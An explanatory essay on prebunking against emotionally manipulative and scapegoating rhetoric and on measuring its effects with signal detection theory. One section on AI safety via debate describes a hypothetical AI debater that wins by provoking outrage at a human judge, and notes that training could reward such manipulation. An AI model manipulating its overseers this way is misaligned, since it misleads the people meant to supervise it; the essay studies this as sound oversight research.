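# Training People to Recognize Emotionally Manipulative and Outrage-Inducing Rhetoric

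## How the training works and why judges of AI debates might need it

Prebunking, or psychological inoculation, means warning people of a manipulation attempt in advance and showing them a weakened, refuted example of it. Psychologists and technology companies use it mostly against misleading content online. They often target emotionally manipulative language, which provokes fear, anger or outrage instead of giving reasons. A plain headline about a hospital visit might read "Elderly patient received poor care after long hospital wait." *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested people on a manipulative version, in which a "sick senior begged for help" and got "TERRIBLE medical care only after ENORMOUS wait." The manipulative version adds begging and capital letters but very little information,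 since it doesn't say how long the wait was or what went wrong with the treatment. Changing a single word can also make language manipulative. A training video used in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom* (O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden, 2026) points out the switch from "climate crisis" to "climate apocalypse."

The wording of the hospital story doesn't show whether it is true. The patient may really have waited nine hours and received terrible care, and a calmly worded headline may be made up. Roozenbeek and colleagues wrote their manipulative test posts to clearly use a technique, but not all of the posts contained a false claim. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, treat the appeal to emotion as a fallacy when it steers people away from evidence, but they grant that a message can be emotionally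 charged without being fallacious. Much of the difficulty in designing this training and judging whether it worked comes from the difference between how a message is worded and whether it is true.

### From refuting claims to teaching techniques

The American social psychologist William McGuire proposed inoculation theory in 1961. Most persuasion researchers of the time studied how to make messages more convincing, but McGuire studied how people resist them. He was partly prompted by the American prisoners in the Korean War who had chosen to stay with their captors, which many observers attributed to brainwashing. His early experiments dealt with truisms, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth every day. People rarely hear such beliefs attacked, so they have little practice defending them. McGuire proposed that a weakened argument against a belief might prepare the mind to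 defend it, just as the weakened virus in a vaccine triggers the body's defenses without causing the illness.

The treatment has two parts. The first is a forewarning, which tells people that someone is going to try to change their minds. A consensus statement for the American Psychological Association by van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, gives the template "people may try to manipulate you by saying X." The forewarning is meant to create what the theory calls threat, the recognition that one's position is open to attack, because a person who feels no threat has no reason to prepare. Forewarning is the usual way to create threat, but *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* notes that merely meeting a counterargument can also do it. The paper also suggests that threat has to reach a threshold, beyond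 which more threat need not add resistance.

The second part is the refuted weak dose, in which the trainer presents the misleading argument along with the reason it fails ("this is not true, because Y"). *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* explains that the refutation weakens the dose. Without it, the trainer has only passed on the misleading argument. McGuire contrasted this method with a "supportive" defense, which only gives reasons for the belief. In his toothbrushing example, someone who has heard ten good reasons to brush their teeth has still never had to answer an objection to it. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) draws the same contrast in proposing how to teach people about the failings of AI assistants. It treats telling students that these systems make things up as a supportive defense, which gives them no experience of being fooled.

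For decades researchers applied the method to particular claims. In one study of climate misinformation, researchers warned participants that some political actors try to mislead people about the subject, then gave them facts and arguments against the misinformation before they saw it in full. Training on particular claims is limited because the trainer has to guess which falsehoods people will encounter and prepare an answer to each, and people can invent falsehoods faster than anyone can check them. The trainer also has to establish the facts, and political disputes are often about what the facts are.

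Technique-based training tries to avoid both problems by teaching a rhetorical technique instead of refuting one claim. Roozenbeek and colleagues argue that very different pieces of misinformation use the same tropes, so a trainer can analyze and teach a trope without knowing which claims it will appear in. They made five short videos on this principle and also ran two of them as advertisements on YouTube. The subjects include emotionally manipulative language and scapegoating, which means blaming a person or group for a problem they did not cause or only partly caused. With this approach, the weak dose can be a harmless or silly example instead of a falsehood that people are likely to meet. The Instagram advertisement that van der Linden and colleagues made against fearmongering, for example, used the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer."

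This changed what people learn from the training, as well as making it more efficient. McGuire was trying to protect a belief that people already held and that he considered sound, while technique-based training protects no particular belief. People who have seen a claim refuted know that it is false, but when they spot a technique, they learn only something about how the speaker is arguing and still have to find out whether the speaker is right.

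The training also assumes that outrage makes falsehoods more persuasive by drawing attention away from the evidence. Phillips, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims*, object that earlier work compared messages that differed in their factual claims as well as their tone. Such comparisons cannot isolate the effect of emotional wording. If that wording does little to make a falsehood believable, training people to notice it solves a smaller problem than the training's designers suppose.

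The training can also be passive or active. In passive formats the learner reads or watches a refutation supplied by the trainer, usually in a text or a video, while in active formats the learner does some of the work, typically in a game or quiz. The consensus statement defines active inoculation as asking people to generate their own counterarguments, but in practice the term is used more broadly. Players of the game *Bad News*, for example, produce misinformation themselves, using the techniques that the game is meant to teach them to recognize. The choice of format depends partly on reach, because a video of a minute or two fits into an advertising slot, while a game needs someone who is willing to sit down and play it.

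### Three outcomes that can come apart

Studies of this training report several kinds of success, and a reader who runs them together will misjudge what a program achieved.

Technique recognition is the ability to tell if a message uses a taught technique, whether or not the message is true. Researchers often measure it by asking people how far they agree that a post is manipulative. Truth discernment is the ability to tell true statements from false ones. Response bias is a general tendency to call items false or manipulative, or to accept them, whatever they are. A person with a strong bias toward calling items false catches many falsehoods but also rejects many true statements.

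Suppose a test contains four headlines about hospitals: one true and one false in plain words, and one true and one false in furious words. Someone who has learned the lesson on emotional language perfectly will mark only the two furious headlines as manipulative and get a full score on technique recognition. But if they then assume that manipulative means false, they will reject the true furious headline and accept the false plain one, so they will judge the truth of only two headlines correctly, no better than guessing. Someone who calls every headline manipulative will also catch both furious ones, and would get a full score on a test made up only of manipulative items.

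Outside the test, how much recognizing a technique helps people judge truth depends on how often false and true messages use it. Recognition helps somewhat when false messages use the technique far more often than true ones, but not when both use it equally often. Better technique recognition is therefore not, by itself, evidence of better truth discernment, and either score can change because people have become more suspicious in general. Accordingly, Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, treat the effect on the accuracy of people's beliefs as a separate question from whether people can learn the techniques.

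### Debate between AI systems

The same skills may also matter outside social media, for people who judge debates between AI systems. One way to train an AI system is to have people judge its behavior and reward what they approve of, but this works less well when its answers are too complicated for a person to judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum debate between two AI systems for such cases. Each system answers the same question, and the two then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge, who may know much less than either debater, decides which of them said the most that was true and useful. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes debate as an approach to "scalable oversight," the attempt to let a less capable evaluator supervise a more capable model.

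Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to know anything about passports beforehand, because each debater has a reason to bring up whatever hurts the other's case. The method depends on the paper's central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

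A mathematical example shows why debate might help a judge settle questions too hard to answer alone. Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, too many for the judge to count. The debater must also give counts for the lower and upper halves of the range that add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too. The opponent picks a wrong half, the debater gives counts for its two halves, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues generalize this into a theorem. With perfect play on both sides, a judge limited to polynomial-time computation (roughly, computation that stays manageable as problems grow) can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to include problems far beyond what such a judge could solve alone. They present the result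 only as an analogy, because the judge in the theorem is an algorithm that never gets the last step wrong. They write that whether human judges are good enough is an empirical question. Researchers have since begun to test it with people as judges, for instance in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023).

In policy debates, the last step is seldom as simple as checking one number. For example, two AIs might debate whether a county should move a night ambulance crew from a village station to the nearest town. The first argues that it should, because the move would add four minutes to the response time on about 300 village calls a year but cut three minutes from about 4,000 town calls. That is 1,200 minutes of extra waiting against 12,000 minutes saved. The second debater disputes none of these figures. It tells the judge, "My opponent has just put a price on your grandmother's life,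 and is content to let her die on her kitchen floor because too few people live in her village to be worth saving."

The second debater is trying to provoke moral outrage, meaning anger at a perceived moral violation together with a wish to condemn or punish. The debater makes a routine tradeoff sound monstrous and hides the fact that many more people will be left waiting if the crew stays where it is. The honest debater can point this out, but doing so means weighing some people's waiting time against other people's, which the judge has just heard described as wicked. The lie took one sentence, and refuting it makes the honest debater look worse, so in a case like this refuting may no longer be easier than lying.

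The same side could also have a good argument. If the village calls were mostly farm accidents with heavy bleeding, four minutes there might matter more than three minutes in town, and a debater might say so angrily. A judge who had learned to mark down any angry speaker would then discount a good argument and reach the wrong answer.

Irving and colleagues mention this danger only briefly. Their rules let a debater win by exposing one flaw in the opponent's case, but they worry that a judge who has heard one misleading point and one "emotionally convincing" point may go on believing the latter. They also ask whether a debate can move people away from moral sentiments that were initially wrong. The weakness would cause more than an occasional bad verdict, because the debaters learn from winning and losing. If provoking outrage wins debates, training will produce debaters that do it. Irving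 and colleagues also suggest that, because human time is expensive, a model trained to predict human verdicts could judge most of the debates. That model would presumably learn the human weakness as well.

The proposal offers some protection because a debater can accuse its opponent of manipulation, and Irving and colleagues recommend telling judges to punish misleading behavior once the other side has exposed it. This gives a debate judge an advantage over someone scrolling alone through a feed. The judge must still be able to tell whether the accusation is fair, which is close to what technique-based training aims to teach. Irving and colleagues list teaching people to be better judges as a possible remedy for weak judging, but they do not say how to do it.

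Can short training, like that now used against online misinformation, teach people to notice when outrage is being used in place of reasons, without also teaching them to distrust true statements made in anger? If so, would people with that training pick the right side more often when judging a debate between two AI systems?

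## Choosing which techniques to teach

A technique is worth teaching if it meets three conditions. Trainers must be able to define it clearly enough that two people reading the same message would usually agree on whether it is there. It must recur across many subjects. It must also be more common in misleading messages than in sound ones, since otherwise spotting it doesn't help the reader decide what to believe.

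Roozenbeek and colleagues took the five techniques in their videos from the literature on argument and manipulation, which consistently treats them as dubious. That judgment concerns the quality of the reasoning, not how common the techniques are. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) had an AI model list up to five persuasive tactics in each of 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. Two researchers then merged about 28,000 different labels into 48 strategies. Emotional appeals were the most common, appearing in about 65% of claims. Scapegoating appeared in 2.1%, character assassination (the closest match to the personal attacks in the videos) in 2.0%, and false dichotomies in 1.9%.

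By this count, three of the five techniques in the videos are rare, while appeals to authority (50%) and cherry-picking (20%) are common but have no video. The count may understate scapegoating, because it covers single claims with room for only five labels, and blame often builds up over a whole speech. Even so, based on frequency alone, a trainer with time for one technique has a much stronger case for teaching emotional language.

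### Defining the two techniques

"The council closed the pool in March because repairs would have cost $400,000" gives a reason for the closure. "Heartless council RIPS the pool away from sobbing children" replaces that reason with an accusation of cruelty. Similarly, "The new allergy drug gave 3 of 200 patients a rash" can become "They are pumping our kids full of a drug that burns their skin."

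These pairs are easy to tell apart, but definitions of the technique vary. Guo and colleagues count emotionally charged "language or scenarios," so a calm account of a horrifying event might qualify. They note that an established list of propaganda techniques has only a partial equivalent, "loaded language," which covers wording alone. A trainer who adopts the broad definition risks teaching people to flag ordinary war reporting. Adding "in place of giving reasons" limits the definition to rhetoric worth objecting to, but it also makes the technique harder to spot, because missing reasons are less noticeable than angry words.

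*Linguistic patterns in pandemic-related content* found that false COVID-19 posts used more emotional and fear-related words than factual content but lacked obvious emotional punctuation. People taught to spot manipulation by capital letters and exclamation marks would miss posts like these.

Scapegoating is harder to define. Compare "Rents rose 12% last year, when the town gained 1,000 households and builders finished only 300 homes" with "Rents rose 12% last year because foreigners are taking our homes." The second sounds like scapegoating, but a reader can't be sure without knowing something about what caused the rise. If nearly all the new households had come from abroad, it would be a crude statement of something roughly true. Teaching techniques was supposed to spare trainers the work of establishing facts, but they have to do some of that work to teach scapegoating.

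Some definitions of scapegoating don't mention the causes of the problem. Guo and colleagues define it as assigning blame "without considering the complete situation," and *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* describes it as blaming people to make a problem seem less complex. Almost any short statement of blame would fit these definitions, since every headline leaves out most of the situation. This difficulty may not show up in tests, because researchers write the test posts to be clear cases. Of the five videos, the one on scapegoating improved recognition the least, perhaps because untrained participants already spotted the technique relatively well.

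Emotional appeals and scapegoating both recur. Guo and colleagues found emotional appeals in 39% to 84% of claims, depending on which of eight broad topics the claims fell under. Emotional appeals also appeared in every major language they examined, from 39% of Polish claims to 80% of Arabic ones. Scapegoating is rarer in their collection but very old. Townspeople in fourteenth-century Europe blamed Jews for the plague, and in 2020 some people blamed their Asian neighbors for COVID-19.

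### Does emotion signal falsehood?

In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) compared Anger reactions on Facebook and outrage in Twitter replies to links from low-quality and trustworthy news sources. The data covered about 1.06 million Facebook links and 44,529 tweets. Low-quality sources drew more anger in all four Facebook data sets, with regression coefficients from 1.23 to 2.33. In three Twitter data sets, the odds of an outraged reply were 1.57 to 2.66 times as high for low-quality sources as for trustworthy ones. In a fourth, which graded sources on a continuous scale of quality, the odds ratio was 1.35.

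The 1.57 figure is probably the most informative because it compares misinformation and trustworthy links posted by the same users. That makes it less likely that the difference arises only because unreliable sources have angrier followers. If 20% of trustworthy links drew an outraged reply (an invented figure), odds 1.57 times as high would mean about 28% for misinformation. This is a real difference, but trustworthy links would still draw plenty of outrage.

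The study also measured how audiences reacted, while the training teaches people to look at wording. Even a dry report that a minister took bribes will make readers angry. McLoughlin and colleagues classified most of their material by source, so a true article from a poor outlet counted as misinformation. Two further experiments used individually fact-checked headlines, including true ones that provoked strong outrage. Participants were more willing to share the outrageous headlines whether they were true or false, which gives honest publishers the same incentive to provoke outrage as dishonest ones.

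*The fingerprints of misinformation* (Carrasco-Farré, 2022) examined wording by comparing 1,743 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Guardian* with about 90,000 from websites classed as fake news, conspiracy theories, clickbait, hate speech, junk science or rumors. A program added up the scores of each text's emotional words, using a dictionary that rates them from −5 to +5. The study's main result is that misinformation relies ten times more on negative sentiment and appeals to morality 37% more.

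The "ten times" figure is misleading, because the factual articles averaged −0.19 and dividing by a number that close to zero gives a huge ratio. Fake news averaged −3.51, and the gap of about 3.3 points is roughly one strongly negative word in an article of several hundred words. Junk science (+2.52) and rumors (+0.86) were more positive than factual news. The measure of moral appeal also rises with the number of negative words, so it is not separate evidence. The comparison is also partly circular, because the people who classified the websites were told to check for frequent capitals and "hyperbolic word choices," so an emotional style made a site more likely to be classified as misinformation.

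Other comparisons show the same pattern, though not uniformly. The consensus statement by van der Linden and colleagues cites a systematic review in which 14 of 15 studies found more emotion-based argument in health misinformation than in factual information. The difference can be tiny in political claims. *Characteristics of Political Misinformation Over the Past Decade* (2024) scored statements checked by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, on a scale from −1 to +1. False statements averaged −0.08 and accurate ones −0.03.

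The difference in negativity between misinformation and accurate statements also changes over time. Schlicht (2025), in *Analyzing the temporal dynamics of linguistic features contained in misinformation*, scored 23,786 PolitiFact statements from 2010 to 2024 and found that the gap had recently narrowed because accurate statements had become more negative. Schlicht scored PolitiFact's summaries of the claims, which may be milder than the original posts. *The Role of the Crowd in Countering Misinformation* (2020) found that misinformation about COVID-19 was mostly positive in tone, perhaps partly because much of it promised cures.

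These inconsistencies support critics who doubt that misleading content has a reliable stylistic signature. In the book *Foolproof*, van der Linden describes a "DNA" of misinformation made up of six techniques: discrediting, emotion, polarization, impersonation, conspiracy and trolling. The philosopher Daniel Williams, reviewing the book in the Boston Review, objects that it "imagines a threat that can be straightforwardly identified." Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad argue in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation* that the field has no reliable way of determining what is true. If so, every comparison of true and false messages is in doubt, including those that count emotional words, because it depends on someone's labels.

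Some misleading content may show no sign of manipulation in its wording. In *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, Goel, Green and colleagues identified articles from reliable outlets that users repurposed to promote potentially misleading narratives. They suggest that this may be far more common than misinformation from unreliable sites.

The critics are right about misinformation as a whole, but a trainer can still make the more modest claim that a particular technique changes the odds that a message is misinformation, at least for some kinds of message. The remaining question is how much it changes them.

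### What spotting a technique is worth

Suppose that 20% of the claims someone meets are false, and that 65% of false claims and 40% of true ones use emotional appeals. Out of 1,000 claims, 200 are false and 130 of those use an emotional appeal. Of the 800 true claims, 320 do. Someone who sees an emotional appeal is therefore looking at one of 450 claims, of which 130 are false. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, puts the same calculation in one line:

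P(false | emotional) = (0.65 × 0.20) / (0.65 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.80) = 0.13 / 0.45 ≈ 29%

The chance that the claim is false has risen from 20% to about 29%, so the claim is still probably true. A reader who rejected every emotional claim would reject 130 false claims and 320 true ones. If true claims also used emotional appeals 65% of the time, the chance would be 0.13 / 0.65, or 20%, the same as before the reader saw the appeal.

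The 40% figure is invented. The 65% is the rate Guo and colleagues found across their whole collection. The collection can't provide a good estimate for ordinary true claims because fact-checkers rated only 4.3% of its claims true, and had selected even those as worth checking. To judge how useful their lesson is, trainers need the rate among the true messages their own learners will see.

A rarer technique can be a stronger sign of falsehood but less useful to teach. If 2.1% of false claims and 0.5% of true ones used scapegoating (the second figure is again invented), a claim that used it would have about a 51% chance of being false, up from 20%. But only about eight claims in 1,000 would use it, and about 196 of the 200 false claims in that 1,000 would not.

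### Anger and blame in true reports

An angry statement that assigns blame may be entirely correct. For example, someone might say of a mining disaster, "The company knew the roof was cracking and sent forty men down anyway, and it is obscene to call that an accident." People who have learned to distrust anger and blame will tend to side with the company. A calm version is not necessarily more honest. "An incident underground resulted in forty fatalities" leaves out who sent the men down and what the company knew.

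The usual reply is that an appeal to emotion is a fault only when it replaces reasons. Van der Linden and colleagues cite Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher of argument, for the idea of an appeal-to-emotion fallacy, but Walton held that such appeals have a legitimate place in argument and become fallacious when they are irrelevant to the question or cover for evidence the speaker lacks. Anger at the mining company is relevant to whether it behaved wrongly, and the speaker has said what the company did.

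In their Instagram study, van der Linden and colleagues add that a communicator can present the same content without exploiting emotion. But taking the word "obscene" out of the sentence about the mine also removes a moral judgment, which the facts may well support. The fact that a message could have been put more calmly is therefore poor evidence that it is manipulative.

A better test is to cross out the charged words and see whether what remains supports the conclusion. In the mining example, what the company knew and what it decided remain, and they support the charge. In the swimming pool example, all that remains is that the council closed the pool. The debater who accused an opponent of letting the judge's grandmother die on her kitchen floor is left with the fact that few people live in the village, which doesn't answer the figures on waiting times. The test separates angry messages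 that give reasons from those that offer only anger, but a message that passes may still be false, since the speaker may have made up the reasons.

Blame needs a test of its own. A learner can ask four things about an accusation:

- What did the accused do or fail to do? Belonging to a group is not an act.
- How did that lead to the harm, and what evidence does the speaker give?
- How much of the harm would have happened without them?
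- Does the blame stop at the people responsible, or does it spread to everyone who resembles them?

Suppose 250 of the 1,000 new households in the town where rents rose came from abroad. With 300 new homes, the town was 700 short. Without the foreign households it would still have been 450 short, so they account for a little over a third of the shortage. Someone who says "Foreigners are taking our homes" blames them for the whole shortage, and blames foreigners in general. This is scapegoating, even though the newcomers had some effect on rents.

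Suppose three landlords who own most of a town's apartments secretly agreed to raise rents together. A tenant holds up their emails and shouts, "These crooks fixed our rents and robbed every family in town!" The tenant is furious, but names an act, shows evidence of it and blames only the people who did it. The blame is justified if rents would otherwise have stayed about the same.

Someone who sees only a headline often cannot answer these questions. They should then conclude that the speaker has not shown who caused the problem, which does not mean the accused are innocent. Exercises on scapegoating should offer "not shown" as an answer alongside "justified" and "scapegoating," because learners who have to choose between only those two will be guessing.

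## Measuring judgment separately from suspicion

After training, the trainer has to find out whether people judge better or have only become more suspicious. A test that contains only manipulative posts cannot separate the two. When Roozenbeek and colleagues tested their videos on YouTube, people read a statement that used a manipulation technique and picked the technique's name from a list. Those who had seen the video about it were right more often. But Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2024) point out in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* that the test did not include a statement that used no technique. People who had seen the video might have found manipulation in such a statement too.

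Tests with only false headlines have the same flaw. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) note in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* that distrust of all news also does harm, since someone who disbelieves a true report that a vaccine works may end up believing that it doesn't. Most of what people see on social media is true, so a program that makes them doubt everything equally will mostly make them doubt true things.

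### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Signal detection theory is a mathematical way of separating skill from suspicion. It grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War, as Stafford recounts in *Helping people spot misinformation*. An operator could catch more aircraft by learning to read the screen better, or just by calling more blips aircraft.

In a test of recognizing manipulation, the hit rate, H, is the proportion of manipulative posts that a person calls manipulative, and the false alarm rate, F, is the proportion of ordinary posts that they call manipulative.

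The theory assumes that every post leaves an impression of being more or less manipulative. The impressions left by ordinary posts form one bell curve and those left by manipulative posts form another, usually further along the scale. The person sets a threshold somewhere on the scale and calls everything above it manipulative. Two numbers describe the result:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

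Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 0.50 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.16 becomes about −1. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves and is zero for someone who is guessing. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centers. d′ measures technique recognition when the test compares manipulative posts with ordinary ones, and truth discernment when it compares true statements with false ones. In both cases, c measures response bias.

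Suppose that before training people catch 60% of manipulative posts and wrongly accuse 30% of ordinary ones. Then z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.30) is −0.524, which makes d′ about 0.78. Two programs both raise the hit rate to 75%:

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| After Program A | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.77 | −0.29 |
| After Program B | 0.75 | 0.30 | 1.20 | −0.08 |

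On a test with only manipulative posts, the two programs would look equally good. But Program A has only made people more likely to call any post manipulative, while Program B has made them better at telling manipulative posts from other posts.

The difference matters more when manipulative posts are rare. Among 1,000 posts of which 100 are manipulative, untrained people would catch 60 and wrongly flag 270 ordinary posts. After Program A, they would catch 15 more and wrongly flag another 144. After Program B, they would also catch 15 more, but without wrongly flagging any additional posts.

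Program B also lowers c a little, even though false alarms stay at 30%, because the curve for manipulative posts has moved and shifted the midpoint between the curves. A change in c therefore doesn't prove that people accuse more ordinary posts, so researchers should report H and F as well as the two indices. Readers also need to check what a study counts as a hit. In studies of news, a hit is usually a true headline judged true, so a higher c means more suspicion rather than less.

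### Why average ratings mislead

Many studies ask for a rating from 1 to 7 instead of a yes or no. The usual analysis subtracts the average rating of one kind of item from the average rating of the other and treats the difference as discernment. Guay and colleagues recommend this kind of analysis, which improves on looking at false items alone. Higham and colleagues object that the difference also depends on how people use the scale.

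Two readers with identical impressions can have different gaps between their average ratings of manipulative and ordinary posts. Suppose both find 69% of manipulative posts and 31% of ordinary ones more manipulative than not, which gives each a d′ of about 1. If one answers only 7 or 1, their ratings average 5.14 for manipulative posts and 2.86 for ordinary ones, a gap of 2.28. If the other answers only 5 or 3, the gap is 0.76. A course that only made people more confident could therefore triple the gap.

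Higham and colleagues show the same thing with a seven-point scale for rating how true headlines seem. They held the distance between the two curves at one standard deviation and changed only the thresholds for each rating. When the imagined raters used the scale evenly, the gap was 1.00. It was 1.18 when they demanded more evidence before giving a high rating, and 2.18 when they answered mostly 1 or 7. Higham compares this to lowering his essay marks after he moved from Canada, where the average was about 70%, to Britain, where it was nearer 62%, even though his opinion of the essays hadn't changed.

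Their remedy is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which uses the order of the ratings but not their numerical values. The researcher first counts only a rating of 7 as "manipulative" and calculates H and F, then counts both 6 and 7 to get another pair, and so on down the scale. The researcher then plots each pair, with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical. Guessing produces a diagonal line, and better discrimination produces a curve that bows toward the top left corner, where people label every manipulative item as manipulative and no others.

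The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen manipulative post gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. If the bell curves are equally wide, the AUC in the worked example is about 0.71 before training, 0.71 after Program A and 0.80 after Program B. Program A only moved people along the same ROC curve. In the three cases that Higham and colleagues constructed, the AUC varied by just 0.019.

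Whether a program appears to work can depend on the measure. In one experiment with the game *Bad News*, Higham and colleagues found a gain in the rating gap but none in the AUC. The dispute over inoculation as a whole is still open, because *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, reports better discrimination without more response bias across 33 experiments.

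### Myside bias

People may also set different thresholds for different speakers. Myside bias is the tendency to accept statements that fit one's views more readily than statements that don't, whether or not the statements are true. Researchers measure it as the difference in c between the two kinds of statement.

Suppose a voter accepts 80% of true statements and 50% of false ones when they favor her party, but 50% of true statements and 20% of false ones when they favor the other party. If a hit is a true statement judged true, her d′ is 0.84 in both cases, so she tells true from false equally well. But her c is −0.42 for statements that favor her party and +0.42 for those that favor the other. The difference, 0.84, is her myside bias. A researcher who pooled all her answers would find that she accepted 65% of true statements and 35% of false ones, and calculate a c of zero.

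Real voters behave much like this. Gawronski, Ng and Luke, in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, showed 373 American Democrats and Republicans 60 headlines without naming the sources. For each party, 15 true and 15 false headlines favored it. Some participants judged whether the headlines were true, and the others said whether they would share them. Participants distinguished true headlines from false ones equally well regardless of which party the headlines favored, but had a much lower threshold for accepting or sharing those that suited their own party.

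Training on outrage could easily make this worse. Someone who learns to treat angry language as a warning sign may apply the lesson only to opponents and hear allies' anger as justified. Their overall hit rate would rise, which would look like success on a test that ignored politics. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng point out in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions* that the studies of inoculation games did not vary whether items suited the player's beliefs, so the games might have increased myside bias without anyone noticing. They recommend tests in which the true and false items each include some that suit the person's beliefs and some that don't.

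They also argue that trainers should find out why people accept falsehoods before deciding what to teach. If people can already tell true from false but accept whatever suits their side, teaching them to tell the difference addresses the wrong problem. Personality questionnaires do a poor job of identifying such people. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 measures of personality and thinking style with judgments about politics and COVID-19 vaccines. Thresholds for accepting claims and myside bias explained much of the variation in who believed false claims, but none of the measures was robustly related to either.

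### What each test design can hide

Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Tune in to the prebunking network!*, wrote manipulative posts and paired each with an ordinary post on the same topic. Each participant saw one post from each pair. This prevents participants from using the topic to tell which posts are manipulative, but people who do well on such clear-cut, invented posts may still miss the technique in ordinary writing. Stafford warns that pooling many studies does not help if they all share this weakness.

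Real headlines are closer to what people normally see, but participants may remember them. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes an early test of *Bad News* in which the researchers invented the false headlines but took the true ones from widely reported news. Participants rated the true headlines near the top of the scale before playing, which made it very hard to tell whether the game changed their judgment of true news.

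**Manipulation or truth.** Biddlestone and colleagues asked participants whether posts were manipulative, and they acknowledge that some of the manipulative posts may have contained a kernel of truth. The answers cannot show whether participants also came to disbelieve the true part. A question about truth can miss what people learned, because they may have learned the technique well without getting better at spotting falsehoods, as Pennycook and colleagues found with a video on emotional language. Asking both questions about a set like the four hospital headlines can show where people have one skill without the other.

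Either question also tells people what to look for. People scrolling through a feed get no such hint, so test scores probably overstate how well they would do there. Asking whether people would share a post can't replace asking whether they think it is true. In the experiment by Gawronski, Ng and Luke, participants distinguished true headlines from false ones fairly well when judging whether they were true, but hardly at all when deciding what to share.

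**Equal or realistic shares.** A test with equal numbers of true and false items estimates d′ most efficiently, but it hides how many false alarms people would raise in daily life. A test with a realistic mix would have to be very long to include enough false items. A reasonable compromise is to measure H and F on a balanced test and then apply them to a realistic share of false items, as in the example of 1,000 posts. The result may still be slightly off, because people who notice that half the items are false may become more suspicious than usual.

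The number of items also affects d′. If someone catches every manipulative post, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite, so Gawronski, Ng and Luke used a standard correction that replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N) and a rate of 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of items of that kind. The highest possible d′ is then about 3.7 with 15 items of each kind. With four of each it is 2.3, and a single mistake changes the score a great deal.

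Studies need a control group because people may change their answers just from taking a test a second time. Seabrooke and colleagues list one experiment in which the control group, which had not played *Bad News*, also became clearly more suspicious between the two tests. Biddlestone and colleagues showed their control group a video about freezer burn. That is a fair comparison for measuring a lesson's effect, but testing whether the lesson does more than a bare warning to watch out for manipulation would take another group that received only the warning.

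The two tests also need different items, and half the participants should take them in reverse order. Otherwise an easier second test can look like learning. A study of 1,002 people in India found that *Bad News* improved discrimination by 0.45 standard deviations, but everyone saw the same first set of headlines before the game and the same second set after it. When Seabrooke and colleagues swapped the sets for about half of 150 Indian participants, the improvement disappeared, though their sample was too small to rule out a very small effect. In *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022), players of *Bad News* rated false items in one set as less reliable after the game by 0.20 standard deviations, but the difference for the other set was only 0.03.

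A lesson on one manipulation technique can also make people more suspicious of ordinary posts unrelated to it, which a test covering only that technique would miss. In the study by Biddlestone and colleagues, participants who watched the video on fake experts rated posts with fake experts as 0.21 standard deviations more manipulative than the control group did. The gap between their ratings of those posts and of the ordinary counterparts hardly grew (0.02). They also became more suspicious of the ordinary counterparts to polarizing posts (0.28) and to conspiracy theories (0.22), two techniques the video didn't cover.

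Right after a training video, people remember the lesson and can guess what the researcher hopes to see. A test some weeks later shows what remains, provided that the people who come back are similar to those who drop out. Skill and suspicion may fade at different rates, so a program could leave people more distrustful even after they have forgotten how to recognize the technique. To detect that, the researcher has to measure both skill (d′) and suspicion (c) in both tests.

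### How people judge news without training

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 results from 67 articles, covering 194,438 people in 40 countries who had received no training. In 298 of the 303, people rated true news as more accurate than false news, and the average difference was large, at 1.12 standard deviations. Most people can therefore already do much of what the training is meant to teach, at least when asked to judge accuracy.

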